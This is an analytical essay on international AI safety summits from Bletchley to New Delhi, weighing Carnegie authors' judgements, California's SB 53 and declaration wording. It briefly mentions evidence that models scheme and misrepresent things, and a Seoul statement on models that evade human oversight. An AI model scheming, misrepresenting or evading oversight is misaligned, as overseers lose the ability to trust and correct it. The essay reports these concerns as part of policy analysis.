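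The promise to stop has fared worst. Neither state law sets a level of risk at which a developer must halt. The EU code goes further by having signatories agree to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but companies still make that judgement themselves. California does hold a company to any promise to pause that appears in its framework, though this could also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pledge a month after the California law took effect, but cited competition as the reason.

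Seoul does not deserve all the credit for this legislation. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, before any of the summits. Seoul made the practice much more common, which gave legislators an existing practice to write into law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable public accountability.

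Two of the Carnegie authors helped shape the California law, SB 53. After Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he asked Cuéllar and two other experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) followed, with Cuéllar as a co-lead and Singer as a lead writer. It endorsed no particular bill, but SB 53 states that it draws on the report's principles. Singer discloses this connection in a note to his article on the law.

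### Cuéllar's defence of the summits

By April 2026 Cuéllar was more critical of company promises than he had been in 2023. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), Nidhi Singh asked him whether the Seoul Commitments had held. He said they "did matter" and were a good start, and that companies had accepted them partly because people adopt a technology faster when they trust it. But he thought the promises were often far too general about which tests companies would run, how involved third parties would be, how much of the results the public would see, and who would hear about serious incidents.

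California's law resolves some of these questions. When large developers release a new model, they must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say what part outside evaluators played, though they may redact sensitive details from the results. They must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. But companies still choose their own tests, and before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits.

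Cuéllar also admitted that developers still might not test every dangerous frontier model before release. In 2023 he had presented Bletchley as the place where governments and companies committed to such testing.

Singh then put to him the usual criticism that summits produce unenforced declarations, promises that companies can abandon, and a photo op for politicians. He replied that he would rather live in a world with these summits than without them, and that progress between countries has always involved many meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. His examples were the eradication of smallpox, the fall in the world's nuclear weapons from about 70,000 to closer to 12,000, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

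Two of these examples support Csernatoni at least as well as they support him. The Montreal Protocol is a binding treaty that sets schedules for cutting production and restricts trade with countries outside it. The United States and Russia made many of their nuclear cuts under treaties that let each side inspect the other, although some reductions were unilateral. In both cases, the meetings mattered because they led to obligations that governments could verify, which is what Csernatoni wants from AI summits.

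Smallpox is a better example for his argument, because the World Health Organization ran the eradication campaign without a special treaty. But governments all wanted the same outcome, a working vaccine already existed, and health workers could see whether cases were falling. AI companies and governments are competing for an advantage, and there is no agreed way to measure how safe a frontier model is.

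One good argument for Cuéllar's view, which he did not make in the interview, is that a weak first agreement can lead to a strong one, as happened with the ozone treaty. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed governments to research and cooperation but did not require any cuts. The Montreal Protocol, which did, followed two years later.

The AI summits have not yet had such a sequel. In early December 2026, more than three years after Bletchley, there was no binding international agreement on frontier AI. The latest text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, is also nonbinding. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies among the call's signatories. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris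 Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

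## How did Carnegie authors judge the turn away from safety at Paris?

Two Carnegie authors anticipated the turn away from safety. In July 2024, Pouget explained why France, as the next host, wanted to move the conversation away from frontier risks. That October, Csernatoni predicted that safety would suffer as a result.

Pouget drew on a report by the French government's AI commission, whose leader was also organising the summit. The commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. It suspected that governments would use those risks to justify rules that make it harder for newcomers to compete with the leading companies, most of which are American. One example was a US executive order that made American computing providers report when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. The commission saw this as economic espionage and an attempt to slow rivals, though Pouget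 notes that the US government imposed reporting duties on its own AI companies too.

France instead promoted openness, meaning open-source models that others can build on and markets that newcomers can enter. Pouget thought this message could appeal widely, because many governments worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers. France also had a credible AI company in Mistral, and China and India found France easier to deal with than Washington or Brussels.

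But he warned that other countries might suspect France of merely protecting its own companies. Denying the risks would not be enough, since public and expert opinion favoured caution and the EU's AI Act would regulate those risks in France anyway. Going back on earlier agreements would probably antagonise allies. He advised France to offer its own account of what could go wrong, including concentrated power, lost jobs and disappearing languages, and to show why openness was a better remedy than security controls.

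### How the forecasts held up

France followed much of this advice. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories of the Paris statement favoured open AI models, opposed market concentration and wanted to study AI's effects on work. They also called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to cooperation on safety, so they did not openly go back on anything. Pouget was right about the appeal, as 58 countries signed, including China and India.

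However, the statement contains almost nothing about dangerous models. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, and the only specific risks the signatories promised to keep addressing are those to "information integrity".

Pouget's warning about allies was half right. Britain refused to sign partly because it thought the statement did too little about national security, the kind of objection he had anticipated. The American objection was nearly the reverse. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, quote Vice President JD Vance telling the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Pouget had written while the Biden administration was promoting the frontier-risk agenda, and France had prepared its case against that position. But within hours of taking office in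 January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded the executive order that had annoyed the French commission.

Csernatoni had made a simpler prediction, that the summit could sideline safety in favour of "more business-friendly agendas". She was right on both counts, though the business agenda was more obvious in the speeches and investment announcements than in the statement, whose signatories also raised human rights, gender equality, consumer protection and AI's use of energy.

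### Csernatoni on Europe's deregulatory turn

Those announcements became part of a broader argument in May 2025, when Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, described a Europe that was loosening its rules to catch up with the United States and China. She cites three sums from the time of the summit, which cover different things:

- €8 billion for AI factories, EU-backed sites that combine supercomputers, data and expertise to help develop AI models;
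- €50 billion for a wider EU investment initiative meant to "supercharge" AI innovation;
- €109 billion of private investment in France, announced by President Emmanuel Macron.

She wants more investment and more European infrastructure. The EU attracted $8 billion in AI venture capital in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States, and three American companies control nearly 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. But she objects that European leaders paired the spending with weaker oversight, when lack of capital, fragmented markets and dependence on foreign suppliers were holding Europe back far more than regulation was.

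Csernatoni's best evidence is the AI liability directive, a proposed law that the European Commission dropped in its 2025 work programme. It would have helped people harmed by AI systems claim compensation by relieving them of part of the burden of proving how a system had caused the damage. She acknowledges critics' fears that the directive would clash with existing liability law, but argues that without it victims face "risks without rights".

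She also cites Vance's warning in Paris against "excessive regulation". American pressure probably encouraged the Commission, but her account shows that the turn began earlier. France had led a group of governments that won national security exemptions from the AI Act, and in 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had blamed restrictive regulation for much of Europe's economic weakness. There is little evidence that the Paris summit caused the change, although it made the change highly visible.

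### Why Cuéllar found the turn reasonable

Cuéllar judged Paris more favorably. In April 2026 Nidhi Singh asked him whether the move away from frontier risks had diluted the safety agenda or corrected it. He "split the difference" and called the move "a predictable and reasonable direction", according to the AI-generated transcript of their conversation. He reasoned that Bletchley had put AI on the international agenda and Seoul had brought in the companies, so it was natural for the third summit to ask what people could do with the technology.

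He also thought Europe's data protection rules had given the world the impression that Europeans saw themselves mainly as regulators. The French hosts wanted to show that European companies and governments could be closer to the frontier and share in the benefits.

His example of combining benefits with safety was ROOST, a project announced at the summit with support from several philanthropies. It builds open-source tools that help smaller companies improve trust, safety and security. These tools are useful, but "trust and safety" in the technology industry usually means protecting people from online abuse, not preventing a frontier model from helping to make a biological weapon. ROOST is therefore weak evidence that the Paris summit still addressed the concerns raised at Bletchley.

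Cuéllar and Csernatoni disagree most clearly about Europe's role as a regulator. Csernatoni thinks strict rules protect people's rights and give Europe influence over standards elsewhere, and that Europe loses both by weakening them. Cuéllar treats Europe's reputation for regulation as something its leaders could reasonably want to change. Pouget was more concerned with whether France could win support for its vision without alienating its allies.

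Cuéllar's second argument was about New Delhi but also applies to Paris. He said that unless a summit takes seriously what everyone could gain from AI, "you cannot really have a global conversation about risks". A government with overstretched hospitals may have little patience for a meeting about hypothetical disasters. If he is right, broader participation should eventually produce broader agreement on risk, but the later summits have not yet produced that agreement.

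When asked which risk people still underestimate, he chose loss of control, citing evidence that models scheme and misrepresent things. He finds the direction reasonable even though the summit declarations stopped addressing that risk at Paris.

Outside Carnegie, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about the risks. Anthropic is one of the American developers that the French commission suspected of benefiting from such talk. Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, defended the energy part of the broader agenda. Climate Action quotes him calling it "strategic and important" to bring companies and energy policymakers together. He also made a more definite commitment than most at the summit, announcing that his agency would open its observatory on AI's electricity use that April.

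### A Chinese safety body on the sidelines

Some attention to safety remained at Paris. At an official side event, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's version of an AI safety institute. A document presented there called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. China also signed the Paris statement, which contains no thresholds.

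Singer and colleagues trace the association to Bletchley. Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since at least the late 2010s, but the new British and American institutes gave them a model to adapt and a reason to want a Chinese counterpart. The association brings together existing institutions, with Tsinghua University at the centre. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy expert Xue Lan. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, publicly championed it.

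The Chinese association is much weaker than the British institute. In June 2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year. Some of the association's member institutions test models, but the association itself does not. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English. Its name also changes with the audience, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

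Singer and colleagues suspect that the Chinese leadership supported the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. They still see the association as a victory for experts who are sincerely worried about AI, and as proof that ideas can spread between rival countries without a treaty. That counts in favour of the first summit more than the third, because the idea came from Bletchley, while Paris provided a venue for it.

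### From "safety" to "security" in London and Washington

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tejas Bharadwaj, in the collection by Singh and colleagues, sees both changes as part of a general shift away from the early safety agenda. He says the institutes broadened their scope from bias and freedom of speech to national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

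The word "broadened" is doubtful, because Singer and colleagues describe both institutes as already testing models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. The new names leave out some concerns but still cover those closest to the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The American institute was weakened. Its founding director resigned soon after the change of government, and the new administration largely dismantled the aid agency through which Washington was to deliver $3.8 million of the $11 million it had promised to the international network of institutes. But the institute, now renamed a centre, kept many of its core functions, and Cuéllar said in 2026 that it remained a "top-notch repository of real knowledge" about testing frontier models.

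This was an awkward result for France. Pouget had described a French campaign against the securitization of AI, but after the summit the two main proponents of securitization tied their institutes even more closely to national security.

### Counting the word "safety"

Bharadwaj also counted references to AI safety in the summit declarations. His table lists 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and none at New Delhi. A new count of "safe" and "safety" in the four main texts, excluding titles, differs from his only for Seoul.

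| Declaration | Bharadwaj's count | "Safe" and "safety" | Approximate length in words | Uses per 1,000 words | Exact phrase "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 15 | 1,130 | 13 | 4 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 12 | 680 | 18 | 7 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 6 | 800 | 8 | 2 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

The Bletchley text published by the UK government contains all 15, not counting its title. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) reaches 14 only if the count includes its title and the word "safeguards".

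The length of the texts matters more. The Seoul text is much shorter than Bletchley's, so it uses the words more often for its size. Adjusted for length, the steady decline in Bharadwaj's table becomes a rise followed by a sharp fall. The exact phrase "AI safety", his column heading, appears only four times in the Bletchley text and twice in the Paris one.

A word count is reasonable evidence of the language governments were willing to endorse. The absence of "safety" from the New Delhi declaration looks deliberate. Bharadwaj reports that a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing resources. The declaration has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI" and recognises a "Trusted AI Commons", apparently the same project with "Safety" removed from its name.

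But the count does not measure how seriously governments took a danger or what they promised to do about it. A single sentence requiring governments to test models would matter more than all the uses in the table. Two of the six uses at Paris are in lists of adjectives such as "safe, secure and trustworthy", and a third is in the name of the Bletchley summit.

The result also depends on which texts are counted. For Seoul, Bharadwaj counts only the leaders' declaration and leaves out the ministerial statement. That statement, reproduced by the Australian government, has a six-paragraph section on safety, including the passages on weapons and on models that evade human oversight.

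### Who signed what

Bharadwaj's signatory figures need some correction. His table gives "9 countries and the EU" for the Seoul Declaration but names ten countries in the same row. The essay lists nine because it leaves out South Korea, the co-host. For Paris, the essay gives 57 states and the table gives 58. The Canadian copy supports 58, although Climate Action reported 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission.

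He lists India, China, Russia, South Africa and Brazil as notable omissions at Seoul. That is correct for the leaders' declaration, which only a small group negotiated, but India, unlike the other four, signed the ministerial statement the next day. That statement contains the series' most specific warning about dangerous models, and India endorsed it less than two years before hosting a summit whose declaration never mentions safety.

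The number of endorsements of the New Delhi declaration grew after the summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations. The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organisations combined. Bharadwaj's figure of 92 countries may include later additions. By any of these counts, the New Delhi declaration was the most widely endorsed of the four. It was also the first that Russia signed.

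### Why Washington and London signed at New Delhi

The United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to endorse the Paris statement. Bharadwaj sees this as India's success in balancing different approaches to AI. A less flattering explanation is that the declaration committed its signatories to very little. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement, and does not mention human rights or global governance. The signatories also promised to respect national sovereignty. American officials at the summit strongly opposed any mechanism for governing AI globally, and the declaration did not require them to accept one.

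Britain's signature on the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain, given its objections to the Paris statement. The declaration recognises "the importance of security in AI systems" but names no threats. Either Britain had other reasons for refusing to sign in Paris as well, or its priorities had changed.

At New Delhi, thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages. Such testing can matter for safety, since a model that behaves well in English may not do so in another language. But unlike the Seoul commitments, these do not cover what a company should do if a model proves dangerous.

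Singh is more enthusiastic about the new direction. She argues that development and access to AI are legitimate aims for international cooperation, and that governments should not have to deal with safety before pursuing them. In her view, India set a precedent that will be hard to reverse. Carnegie India was a "knowledge partner" to one of the summit's working groups and contributed to its library of successful AI projects, so her praise calls for some of the same caution as Cuéllar's praise of Bletchley.

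Her co-authors are less enthusiastic. Adarsh Ranjan points out that India signed voluntary principles on energy-efficient AI at the summit, but that developers can build a data centre there without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment. Companies also announced huge investments in Indian data centres at the summit, although the country is already short of water. Promises still went unenforced after the focus moved from safety to development.

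Bharadwaj wants Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, to work out what "secure" and "trustworthy" AI should require in practice. He also suggests an international institution for independent audits of AI models, inspired by CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The institution would give poorer countries and start-ups access to tests that only large companies and state-backed institutes can currently afford. He concedes that the leading AI countries have little interest in a global watchdog.
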